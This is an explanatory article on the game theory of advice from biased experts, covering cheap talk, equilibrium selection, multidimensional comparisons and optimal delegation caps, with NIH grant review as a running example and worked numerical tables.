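# Getting honest advice from a biased expert: one-off advice, delegation and repeated dealings

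## The problem: an adviser who knows more and wants something else

The economic theory of advice covers decisions in which one party chooses, another has the information the choice depends on, and the two want somewhat different things. For example, lawmakers listen to industry insiders, and company boards listen to managers whose own divisions are at stake. The subject is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of it descends from a single model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), which shows how much a self-interested expert will reveal. Many later papers examine how the listener can get more from the expert.

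The principal makes the decision, and the expert has the information; many papers use the terms "receiver" and "sender" instead. The state is a fact unknown to the principal but known, at least in part, to the expert. The expert sends a message about the state, and the principal then takes an action. Bias is the gap between the action the expert wants and the action the principal would want with the same information.

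A grant agency has all of these parts. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went through a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*. The reviewers, mostly working scientists, sit on committees and score proposals, but the directors of NIH's institutes decide what gets money. So the institute is the principal, a reviewer is an expert, the quality of the project is the state, and the score is the message. Reviewers are biased because scientists tend to think their own field deserves more money.

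That bias is hard to measure, because a reviewer who favours her own field may simply know which work in it is good. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The working paper, Li (2011), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains the method. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good applicants attract more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse bias with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. One more related permanent member raised an applicant's chance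 of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality.

Yet removing the influence of related reviewers would have lowered the quality of the funded research by two to three percent, as measured by later publications and citations. The difference is small and the measure is rough. In the published abstract, which is more guarded than the draft, the benefits of expertise only "weakly" dominate the harm from bias. Even so, the result casts doubt on the obvious remedy of using only disinterested reviewers. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li calls getting the reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest "a much harder problem".

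### Cheap talk, equilibrium and commitment

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it at the time. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still be worth something, because people act on them, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

Their example has an employer with two jobs, one demanding and one easy, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks the two equally likely and wants to match the job to her ability. Suppose a high-ability Sally would be bored in the easy job and a low-ability Sally would be overwhelmed in the demanding one. Then she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word. Now suppose the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability.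 Then she would claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

Both predictions rest on the idea of an equilibrium. This is a pair of plans, one for what the expert says in each state and one for what the principal does after each message, such that neither party could gain by changing plans while the other's stays put. The principal's beliefs after each message must also follow from the expert's plan by the ordinary rules of probability. (The full name is perfect Bayesian equilibrium.)

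A game can have several equilibria, and every cheap-talk game has at least one, called a babbling equilibrium, in which the advice is useless. If the employer ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, the employer is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin find babbling an absurd prediction when interests agree, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. But babbling is a useful baseline for judging other arrangements, because the principal can always do at least this well by not listening.

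How the principal can do better than the floor often depends on commitment, the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would be advantageous. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Wolitzky (2024) sorts related theories by who has this power. In cheap talk, neither party does. A principal who can commit to a rule for acting on the expert's messages can achieve more, because the rule can require actions the principal would not choose after hearing them. One such rule is delegation, which lets the expert pick from a set of permitted actions. When the expert can commit to a disclosure policy, the theory is called Bayesian persuasion. Theories in which the expert can offer documents or other proof are separate, because the truth then limits which messages the expert can send.

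Around half of NIH's institutes and centers used to set a payline, a cutoff in reviewers' scores, and normally funded the applications that fell within it (NIH 2025). They made exceptions in both directions, though Li counts fewer than four percent of applications in her data as funded out of order. From the January 2026 round, the institutes stopped relying on paylines and now use more discretion, weighing scores and written critiques alongside priorities and budgets. NIH's stated reasons concern clarity for applicants and the breadth of its research rather than disciplining reviewers, but the change does alter how a reviewer can expect a given score to affect funding.

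### A sliding scale

The simplest version of Sobel and Crawford's model has a state θ that can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The principal chooses an action *a*, also a number, and loses (*a* − θ)². The expert knows θ exactly and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is the bias, set to 0.1 throughout. The action could be a project's budget, as a share of the largest possible grant. When the project merits 0.4, a reviewer with this bias would like it to get 0.5.

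A principal who could see θ would set *a* = θ and lose nothing. That is the first best, meaning what the principal would earn by seeing the expert's information directly. A principal who ignores the expert does best to choose the average, 0.5, and then loses the variance of θ:

∫₀¹ (θ − ½)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

Any arrangement for getting advice in this example therefore has at most 0.083 to win.

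In Wolitzky's analysis, the principal responds to any message by choosing the average of the states that remain possible, so its expected loss is the variance that remains after the message. The expert's expected loss is that variance plus *b*². With *b* = 0.1, the expert's expected loss is 0.093 if the principal learns nothing, 0.01 if the principal learns everything, and in between if the principal has partial information.

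So the expert also wants the principal to be well informed, on average, and would sign an enforceable promise of honesty. But once she has seen the state, she has a reason to exaggerate. If the principal takes her at her word, an expert who sees 0.4 will say 0.5. If the principal knows this and subtracts 0.1, the expert will say 0.6. More generally, Farrell and Rabin point out that whatever discount *c* the listener applies, the speaker can add *b* + *c*. They also note that this argument assumes a meaningful message must be precise. Vaguer statements, which place the state somewhere in an interval, can still be credible when the bias is small enough.

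### Funding projects

The second example comes from Fonseca (2023), in *Keeping Experts Honest*, whose motivating case is peer review at agencies like NIH. One project arrives each period. It is good with probability *q* = 0.4 and bad otherwise, independently of earlier projects. The expert gets a private yes-or-no signal about it, which is right with probability *p* = 0.75, and then recommends funding or rejection. Funding a good project pays the principal +1, funding a bad one pays −1, and rejection pays 0. Four things can happen, with these probabilities:

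| | Signal "yes" | Signal "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good project | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bad project | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Without advice the principal should fund nothing, because funding everything pays 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 per period. Funding exactly when the signal is "yes" pays 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. In symbols this is *pq* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *p* + *q* − 1. So the first best here is 0.15 per period, against a floor of 0. It is well short of the 0.40 that a principal with perfect foresight would earn, since even an honest expert is wrong a quarter of the time. (Readers who go to Fonseca's paper should know that it labels the quantity *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) the signal's "accuracy". The formula in fact gives the chance of a "yes" signal, 0.45 here; the accuracy is *p*.)

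The expert puts weight λ, called the alignment, on the principal's payoff and weight 1 − λ on seeing the project funded, whether it is good or bad. Both parties know λ. To the expert, a funded good project is worth λ + (1 − λ) = 1, a funded bad one is worth −λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 2λ, and a rejected project is worth 0.

Suppose the principal simply does whatever the expert recommends. After a "yes" signal the expert is happy to say so. After a "no" signal the chance that the project is good is 0.10/0.55, or 2 in 11, and recommending it anyway gives her an expected

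(2/11) × 1 + (9/11) × (1 − 2λ) = 1 − (18/11)λ.

This beats the zero the expert gets from an honest "no" whenever λ is below 11/18, about 0.61. An expert with λ = 0.7 is honest without further incentives, so a principal who obeys her earns the full 0.15. An expert with λ = 0.6 puts more weight on the principal's payoff than on her own taste for funding, but still recommends every project. A principal who obeyed her would lose 0.20 per period, which is worse than never asking.

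The threshold is that sharp partly because the reviewer sees only a yes-or-no signal. In a related model in Li's working paper, the reviewer sees a finer measure of quality and gets a personal bonus from funding work in her own area. A moderately biased reviewer sets too low a standard but still turns down the weakest proposals, so her "yes" is somewhat informative and the committee follows it. Her advice becomes useless only when the bonus exceeds a certain size. Real reviewers give graded scores, so they are probably closer to this case.

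In Fonseca's model, the expert returns every period, and everyone sees how the funded projects turned out. The principal can therefore bargain with the expert's influence over later decisions, which isn't possible in a single conversation. How much that influence is worth depends on how patient the parties are. Both multiply a payoff one period away by a discount factor δ, a payoff two periods away by δ², and so on. With δ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away counts for about 35 percent of the same payoff today. Fonseca multiplies the discounted total by 1 − δ to get an average per period, so the first best is 0.15 for every δ.

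### How credible advice can be

In *Giving and Receiving Advice*, Sobel (2013) reviews the research that grew out of the model he co-invented three decades earlier. He observes that differences in information cause waste, and asks whether people could avoid it just by talking. In the simplest settings they cannot. A seller who reveals the quality of the goods may lose all bargaining power, and an employer who believes what applicants claim invites them to exaggerate. With some realistic complications, though, talking can help.

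Sobel illustrates most of the ideas with one informed party who advises one uninformed decision-maker, as in both examples above. He treats the credibility of the advice as a fundamental question.

In the sliding-scale example, a smaller bias allows more informative advice. Wolitzky calls working out how far this lesson extends to richer settings an important goal of the literature. In pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, no equilibrium is better for either party than babbling. Wolitzky adds that the two parties have some common interest more often than one might expect.

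Advice can also be lost for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. To cope with the number of applications, NIH has cut the share that most committees discuss from about half to 30–35 percent, and its summary statements no longer include paragraphs describing the committee's discussion. The institutes now learn less of what reviewers know, even when the reviewers are honest, and better incentives would not solve this problem.

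Many papers study advice that the same people give and take repeatedly. Sobel showed in 1985 how an expert can build up credibility and then exploit it. Fonseca reviews the large body of work since then, including Margaria and Smolin (2018) on what very patient parties can achieve through repeated cheap talk, and Kolotilin and Li (2021) on advisers and decision-makers who can make each other voluntary payments. Fonseca's own model rules out payments, as a grant agency more or less has to, so the principal has only its future decisions to offer or withhold.

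## What one conversation can carry

An expert with a modest bias can say credibly that a project's merit is low or high, but not that it is exactly 0.4. Sobel and Crawford showed that in every equilibrium she reports, in effect, only which of a limited number of ranges contains the state. (Their published proof contained some mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired, but the theorem is correct.)

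### Why messages become ranges

Suppose the principal answers one message with action *a* and another with a higher action *a*′, and the expert uses each message in some states. Then there is a state *t* in which she is indifferent between the two actions. Her ideal action there is *t* + *b*, and she cares only about how far the principal's action is from her ideal, so *t* + *b* must be midway between *a* and *a*′. She prefers *a* in any lower state and *a*′ in any higher one.

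A principal who hears the message for *a* infers that the state is no higher than *t*, so she won't choose an action above *t*. This puts *a* at least *b* below the expert's ideal, and *a*′ at least *b* above it. The two actions are therefore at least 2*b* apart. Only a few such actions fit between 0 and 1, so the principal responds in only a few different ways, even if the expert can choose from infinitely many messages.

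The indifferent expert also determines where the ranges end. Let there be *N* ranges, with boundaries *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, and so on up to *t*_N = 1. The principal answers each message with the midpoint of its range. At the boundary *t*ᵢ, the midpoints on either side must be equally far from what the expert wants:

(*t*ᵢ + *b*) − (*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 = (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2 − (*t*ᵢ + *b*),

which rearranges to

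*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

So each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Adding up the first *i* lengths gives the boundaries:

*t*ᵢ = *i*/*N* − 2*b*·*i*(*N* − *i*).

The state falls in a range of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the variance that remains is then ℓ²/12. Summing ℓ³/12 over the ranges gives the principal's expected loss:

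1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from *N* equal ranges, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

With *b* = 0.1, two ranges are possible, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, but three are not, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The boundary is at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the principal chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from either action. The principal loses 0.031 on average, compared with 0.083 without advice, so a single conversation captures about 63 percent of what there was to win. The same formulas give the results for other biases:

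| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Boundaries | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The low ranges are always narrower than the high ones. A reviewer who tends to ask for too much can be fairly precise about a weak project, because she has little reason to make it sound worse than it is, but her praise has to stay vague.

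At *b* = 1/4 the lower of two ranges shrinks to zero. An expert who sees a worthless project then wants it to get 0.25, halfway between the 0 it would get if she admitted the truth and the 0.5 it would get if the principal learned nothing. Even in this worst case she gains nothing by telling the truth, so the principal learns nothing from her advice.

These results depend on the expert being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky considers a state that can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, so the smallest possible lie raises the action by 0.25. An expert with a bias of 0.1 tells the whole truth, because that lie would move the action further from the one she wants. With a bias of 3/16, the figure Wolitzky uses, she would lie. For any fixed bias, lying becomes worthwhile if the possible states are close enough together.

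### An expert who always wants the same thing

When a budget can be set anywhere on a sliding scale, the expert wants a bigger one than the principal does, but both want a weak project to get less than a strong one. This shared preference makes it possible for her advice to be informative. A salesperson on commission may not share even that much with the customer, because she may want the sale whether or not the product suits him. Economists call such motives state-independent, meaning that the expert ranks the possible actions the same way whatever the truth is.

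If the action is a single number and the expert always wants it higher, her advice is as uninformative as Sally's claim to high ability when the demanding job pays much better. Every message she uses must lead to the same action. In the funding example, any expert below the alignment threshold of 0.61 is effectively in this position, so one conversation with her is worth nothing to the principal.

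An expert who couldn't be believed about any one issue can sometimes credibly rank several, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in *Comparative cheap talk* (2007). In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), they proved that some comparison is always credible, however lopsided her interests, if she has information on at least two dimensions, the listener knows what she wants, and what she wants doesn't depend on the facts.

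Suppose a reviewer reports on two projects whose merits θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agency sets each budget equal to expected merit. The reviewer wants both budgets as large as possible, but cares four times as much about project 1, which is in her own field, so her payoff is 4*a*₁ + *a*₂. If she could only say which project was better, she would always name project 1. But the agency can instead take "project 2" to mean that θ₂ is above the line 0.5 + 0.36(θ₁ − 0.5), which runs through the middle of the square of possible merits, and "project 1" to mean that it is below.

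If she says "project 1", the budgets are about 0.56 and 0.26, and if she says "project 2", they are about 0.44 and 0.74. Praising her own field raises its budget only slightly and lowers the other project's budget a lot. Both pairs of budgets are worth 2.5 to her, so she has no reason to lie. The agency's expected loss over the two projects falls from 0.167 to 0.106.

The general proof rotates the line. After half a turn the two messages have swapped meanings, so any advantage one had over the other has changed sign and must have been zero at some angle in between. With linear preferences like this reviewer's, the expert can keep dividing the regions until she has revealed almost everything on all but one dimension.

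The reviewer is no better off for having talked, since two budgets of 0.5 would also have been worth 2.5 to her. Other experts do gain. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a seller has two products and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer's value for each product, and for walking away, is uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, each product has an expected value of ½ and she makes a sale half the time. If she says which is better, that product's expected value and the chance of a sale both rise to ⅔. In general, an expert gains from talking if she prefers extreme estimates to middling ones, and loses if she prefers the reverse. An expert who would lose might decline to talk, though the standard theory doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which she talks.

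Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that even comparisons can become unreliable when the expert's bias is large. They keep the assumption that the expert's ideal action moves with the state, as on the sliding scale, but give the bias a direction as well as a size. A reviewer who wants both budgets to exceed merit by the same amount disagrees with the agency about the total but not about the difference. News about the difference, however, usually changes the agency's estimate of the total too. When her bias is large, she cares overwhelmingly about the total, so she reports whichever comparison raises it.

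Such talk works only if the comparison reveals nothing about the disputed dimension. The two uniform merits above happen to meet this condition, since the expected total is 1 whichever project is better. In their working paper, Levy and Razin show that when the conflict is large enough, a small change in the distribution, the preferences or the direction of the bias would destroy this special case. Tilting the line doesn't help, because when preferences depend on the state, the line has to run through the states in which the expert is indifferent.

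The two results are closer than they look. Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that as this kind of bias grows, preferences approach linear, state-independent ones, and the gain from lying in their equilibria approaches zero. An exact equilibrium can therefore disappear even though the expert would gain very little by lying. Whether that matters depends on how readily one expects experts to lie for such small gains.

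This near-indifference is also a weakness. In these equilibria, an expert with state-independent motives has no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either. *Robust Communication* (2025) starts from this problem. Wolitzky worries that a slight private preference for one of the actions would decide what the expert says, so her message would no longer depend on the state. A slight preference for honesty would have the opposite effect.

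### The expert's best payoff

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) show in general how much an expert with fixed motives can gain by talking, and they illustrate the result with a think tank that advises a lawmaker. There are two reforms, one good and one bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if they are at least 75 percent sure that it is good. The think tank values the status quo at 0, reform 1 at 1 and reform 2 at 2, regardless of which reform is good.

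If the lawmaker believed everything, the think tank would always name reform 2, so plain honesty is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, praise of reform 2 is less informative. The think tank names reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also one time in three when it is bad. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is exactly 75 percent sure it is good, and so is willing to pass it only half the time. Sending that message is therefore worth 1 to the think tank. "Reform 1" is fully convincing and is also worth 1, so the think tank is content to send either message.

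Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the expert can achieve a payoff above what she would get by staying silent if and only if some way of releasing information would guarantee her at least that payoff after every message. Honestly naming the good reform would guarantee the think tank a payoff of 1, and no other way of releasing information would guarantee it more, so 1 is its best equilibrium payoff.

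The result can also be shown by graphing the expert's payoff against the principal's belief and filling in the dips with horizontal lines. The filled-in graph, called the quasiconcave envelope, shows the most she can get from cheap talk. The lines have to be horizontal because every message she sends must give her the same payoff. If she could commit to a disclosure policy, the lines could also slope, and the think tank would get 5/3.

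Both the lawmaker and the think tank would do better if the think tank always named the good reform. Suppose passing the good reform is worth ⅓ to the lawmaker and passing the bad one −1, which are Wolitzky's numbers for the same example. The lawmaker's expected payoff is then 1/9, compared with ⅓ under honesty, and the think tank averages 1 instead of 1.5. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, show that this kind of waste is typical. Under mild assumptions, when an expert's motives don't depend on the state, any cheap talk that affects the action is inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make one party better off without hurting the other.

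### Choosing among equilibria

The formulas for the sliding scale give the largest possible number of ranges, but there is also an equilibrium with each smaller number. With *b* = 0.1, the parties may use two ranges or babble. Before the expert sees the state, both prefer two ranges, which lower each party's expected loss by about 0.05 compared with babbling. Crawford and Sobel used this shared preference to argue for the most informative equilibrium. Once the expert has seen the state, though, she may prefer babbling. If she sees 0.35, for example, she wants 0.45, which is closer to the 0.5 chosen under babbling than to the 0.65 chosen after "high".

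In 1993 Joseph Farrell proposed a test that relies on the parties having a common language. Suppose the expert makes an unexpected statement, such as "the state is below 0.2". The principal should believe it if the expert would want it believed in exactly the states it describes. Farrell called such statements credible neologisms, and held that a sound equilibrium should have none.

Babbling fails this test. If the principal believes the statement "below 0.2" and chooses 0.1, an expert prefers this to the babbling action of 0.5 exactly when the state is below 0.2. The two-range equilibrium also fails. If the principal believes "above 0.63" and chooses about 0.82, an expert prefers this to 0.65 exactly when the state is above 0.63. No three-range equilibrium exists at this bias, so the parties can't add the new statement to the existing two and remain in equilibrium. In lecture notes from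 2007, Sobel remarks that credible neologisms typically destroy every equilibrium, which makes Farrell's test too strict for this model.

Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel proposed a milder test, which an equilibrium passes if the expert who sees the lowest state would not want to prove it even if she could. With *b* = 0.1, she wants an action of 0.1. Babbling fails because it gives her 0.5, and she would prefer the 0 that comes with proof. The equilibrium with two ranges passes because it gives her 0.15, which she prefers to 0. In the sliding-scale model, only the equilibrium with the most ranges can pass.

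Two small changes to the model help justify this test, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises both. Chen adds a few experts who always tell the truth and a few principals who believe whatever they hear. Kartik gives the expert a small penalty for lying. As the honest experts and naive principals become rare, or the penalty for lying approaches zero, only the most informative equilibrium remains.

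The reason is easiest to see when some experts are honest. Suppose all the strategic experts claim the highest possible state. Then only an honest expert would claim 0, so the principal believes that claim. A strategic expert who sees a state near 0 would do better to claim 0 too, so the babbling is not an equilibrium. Both proofs also assume that an expert never makes a lower claim in a higher state, and Wolitzky notes that it isn't clear how far either assumption would work without the other.

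These arguments all depend on words having their ordinary meanings. In the bare model, messages are interchangeable labels, so the parties could swap "low" and "high" without changing the outcome, and no message could be a lie. Real experts and principals share a language, and some people dislike lying, so the most informative equilibrium seems a reasonable prediction, though it has to be tested in experiments.

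### When the expert's favourite action doesn't reveal the principal's

On the sliding scale, a principal who learned the expert's favourite action could subtract *b* to find its own, so the expert has to blur her advice. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study a model where the principal can't make this calculation, and they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The expert says exactly which action she wants, the principal takes it, and the result is efficient.

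The actions in their model run from 0, the status quo, up to some limit *q*, and each produces an outcome. The principal wants an outcome of 0 and the expert wants *b*, but the status quo outcome is higher than both. The outcomes follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. As the action increases, the outcome falls at an average rate of *m*, with variance σ² per unit of action. The expert knows the whole path, while the principal knows only its starting point, *m* and σ².

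Suppose first that there is no upper limit on the action. The path is then certain to reach *b* somewhere, and the expert recommends the first action at which it does. The principal understands that this action serves the expert's interests. Smaller actions are worse, because the path hasn't yet come down to *b*. Going further by an amount *x* would improve the expected outcome but add risk, giving an expected loss of

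(*b* − *mx*)² + σ²*x*.

Near *x* = 0, this rises with *x* if σ² is greater than 2*bm*, so the principal follows the recommendation whenever *b* ≤ σ²/(2*m*). With *b* = 0.1 and *m* = 1, a variance of 0.2 is enough. A better action almost certainly exists, but the principal doesn't know where it is.

Advice can also work when the bias is larger, if the range of actions is short enough. The path may then never get down to *b*, in which case the expert recommends the action whose outcome is closest to *b*, which is also the best one available for the principal. The principal can't tell whether this has happened, so overriding the advice is riskier than before. Aybas and Callander show that for any bias smaller than the status quo outcome, some range of actions is short enough that the principal follows the advice.

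The utility functions are the same as on the sliding scale, and the bias is still constant and known. The result reverses because the principal can infer less. On the sliding scale, the relation between actions and outcomes has only one unknown, so a single precise recommendation lets the principal work out the outcome of every action. Here, the recommendation reveals something about other actions, but not enough to show the principal which of them it would prefer.

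Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make precise advice possible. In an earlier model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, the principal doesn't know whether the expert is biased by *b* or not at all. If the expert named her favourite action, the principal would choose something between that action and the action minus *b*. A biased expert would expect this and exaggerate, so precise advice would break down again. Aybas and Callander's expert succeeds only because the principal wouldn't adjust her recommendation even slightly.

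Their equilibrium also survives Farrell's test, since an expert who already gets the best available action can't gain from a new statement. But the principal may not do well even though the equilibrium is efficient. With no limit on the action, the principal always loses *b*², which is 0.01 when *b* = 0.1 and grows with the bias. The outcome is the same as if the principal had let the expert make the decision.

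## Letting the expert decide, within limits

A principal who can get only vague advice may do better by letting the expert decide. On the sliding scale, an expert who is free to choose takes θ + 0.1 in every state, so the principal always loses 0.1² = 0.010. If the principal instead listens to her and then decides, it loses 0.031 on average, about three times as much. Delegation makes full use of what the expert knows, but her bias affects every decision.

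### Delegation or advice

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should prefer delegation to advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. On the sliding scale, full delegation loses *b*². With two or more ranges, the unequal lengths alone add at least *b*² to the loss from talk, so full delegation is better than any informative advice. Once the bias reaches 0.25, talk is useless and deciding alone loses 1/12. Delegation is still better than deciding alone until *b*² exceeds 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29, which is also the standard deviation of the state, a common measure of uncertainty.

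So if these are the only options, the principal should always either hand the decision to the expert or ignore the expert, rather than listen to the advice and then decide.

Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal should delegate to an intermediary. Suppose the expert's bias is 0.25. If the principal delegates fully to the expert, the principal's loss is 0.0625. If the principal instead delegates to a manager with a bias of 0.125, the manager and the expert disagree by only 0.125, so the manager can learn from the expert which of two ranges contains the state. The principal's loss falls to 0.052.

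*Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's ranking of delegation over advice can reverse if the principal controls how much the expert knows. Suppose an expert with a bias of 0.1 learns only which fifth of the scale contains the state. If it is the fifth from 0.2 to 0.4, her best estimate is 0.3 and she wants the principal to choose 0.4. The principal will choose 0.3 if she tells the truth and 0.5 if she tells the smallest upward lie, which is no closer to what she wants, so she has no reason to lie. The principal loses 0.0033, a third of what it loses by delegating to a perfectly informed expert. A firm that decides which figures its managers see might be able to arrange this, but a grant agency probably couldn't, because its reviewers already know their fields.

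In the funding example, delegation adds nothing, because the expert would fund exactly the projects she would recommend to a principal who obeyed her. Limits don't help either. There are only two actions, so forbidding one leaves the expert nothing to decide. If the principal offered a choice of funding probabilities, an expert below the alignment threshold would always pick the highest.

### The best cap

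When the possible actions lie on a scale, the principal has more ways to limit the expert. Bengt Holmström asked in 1977 which actions a principal should permit, a set now known as the delegation set. Any rule the principal commits to for acting on the expert's reports also amounts to a menu of permitted actions, because the expert can work out which report leads to which action and choose the report that gets her the action she likes best.

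Since the expert always wants a higher action than the principal does, the obvious limit is a cap, *c*. She takes θ + *b* when that is below the cap, and *c* otherwise. The principal loses *b*² in states below *c* − *b* and (*c* − θ)² in the rest, so its expected loss is

(*c* − *b*)*b*² + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. Substituting that value gives the loss under the best cap:

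*b*² − 4*b*³/3.

With *b* = 0.1 the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087. The expert takes her preferred action in states up to 0.8. In higher states she takes 0.9, which is the average of those states and so what the principal would choose if it knew only that the state was above 0.8. A higher cap would help in states above 0.9 but do more harm in those between 0.8 and 0.9.

| Bias *b* | Loss from talk | Loss from full delegation | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
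|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

At small biases, delegating without a cap achieves most of the gain. At a bias of 0.3, delegating is worthwhile only with the cap. At a bias of 0.5, the expert wants at least 0.5 in every state, so she always chooses the cap and her information has no effect on the decision.

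The expert prefers this arrangement to advising, too. With *b* = 0.1 her expected loss is 0.041 under talk and 0.003 under the cap.

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that no other rule does better for the principal in this example, even one that chooses actions partly at random. Because the expert dislikes risk, the principal could make her accept lower actions by attaching more risk to high ones, but the principal would be no better off overall.

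But the risk does more harm than good. Suppose the principal wants to lower the average action by 0.02 in every state below 0.5. That would reduce its expected loss by 0.0018. To stop the expert from reporting a higher state, however, the principal must make the outcome of higher reports less predictable, and this extra risk also affects the states above 0.5, where it brings no benefit. The added variance raises the principal's expected loss by at least 0.015, more than eight times the reduction.

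### When gaps help

A principal could also forbid actions in the middle of the scale, such as everything between 0.4 and 0.5. An expert who wants one of those actions then takes 0.4 or 0.5, whichever is closer. When all states are equally likely, this raises the action as often as it lowers it, so the average bias stays the same, but the actions fit the state less well. The principal's expected loss in the affected states rises from 0.010 to 0.0108.

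A gap can help if the lower states are much more common, because the expert then moves down more often than up. With a bias of 0.1, a narrow gap helps only where the probability of a state falls by more than 63 percent for every 0.1 up the scale.

Gaps in the set of permitted actions are more useful when the expert is too cautious. Suppose her ideal action is 0.375 + θ/4, so that she agrees with the principal when θ is 0.5 but responds only a quarter as strongly to the state. If she can choose freely, the principal loses 0.047 on average. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, she can't choose a compromise between them, so she picks 0.25 in states below 0.5 and 0.75 in states above it. The principal's average loss then falls to 0.021.

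Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out many cases of this kind in 1991, including some in which the best delegation set is two separate intervals. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek (2008) and Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell (2013) gave conditions under which a single interval is best for much more general preferences and distributions. For a constant upward bias, the main condition is still that the probability must not fall too steeply. Alonso and Matouschek applied the theory to regulating monopolies, and Amador and Bagwell applied it to trade agreements.

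Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, connect these results to the theory of persuasion, in which one party controls what another learns. They show that any problem of choosing which actions to permit is equivalent to a problem of choosing what to disclose, with the roles of actions and states swapped. The permitted actions become the boundaries between the ranges of states that the other party can tell apart. An interval of permitted actions therefore becomes an interval of states disclosed exactly, and a gap between permitted actions becomes a range of states that the other party can't distinguish from one another.

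Suppose someone must choose whether to act, and may first order one test from a menu. Each test shows whether the state is above or below some cutoff. Choosing a test is a delegation problem, with the cutoffs as the permitted actions. It is also a disclosure problem, because the cutoffs divide the states into ranges, and learning which range contains the state would lead the person to the same decision as the best single test.

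Converting one problem into the other changes the payoffs, so the two methods aren't interchangeable in a given situation. In one of Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's examples, someone who wants to match a state between 0 and 1 learns only whether it is above 1/3, so they choose 1/6 or 2/3. If the same person knew the state but could choose only 1/6 or 2/3, they would switch from 1/6 to 2/3 at 5/12 instead. The equivalence is useful because a solution to one problem also solves the other. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use it to show that a regulator facing a monopolist with unknown costs should set a price cap, if demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak. The cap should be higher if the monopolist can leave the market.

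### When the principal doesn't know the odds

The best cap depends on how likely each state is, which a principal in a new field may not know. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) study a principal who wants to minimise expected loss under the worst-case distribution of states.

The best rule has up to three parts. If the bias is small in low states and grows with the state, the expert gets her ideal action in the lowest states. In the middle, each report leads to a different lottery over actions, whose average is below her ideal action. All the highest reports lead to the same lottery. With a constant bias, the first part disappears and the last part begins at 1 − *b*.

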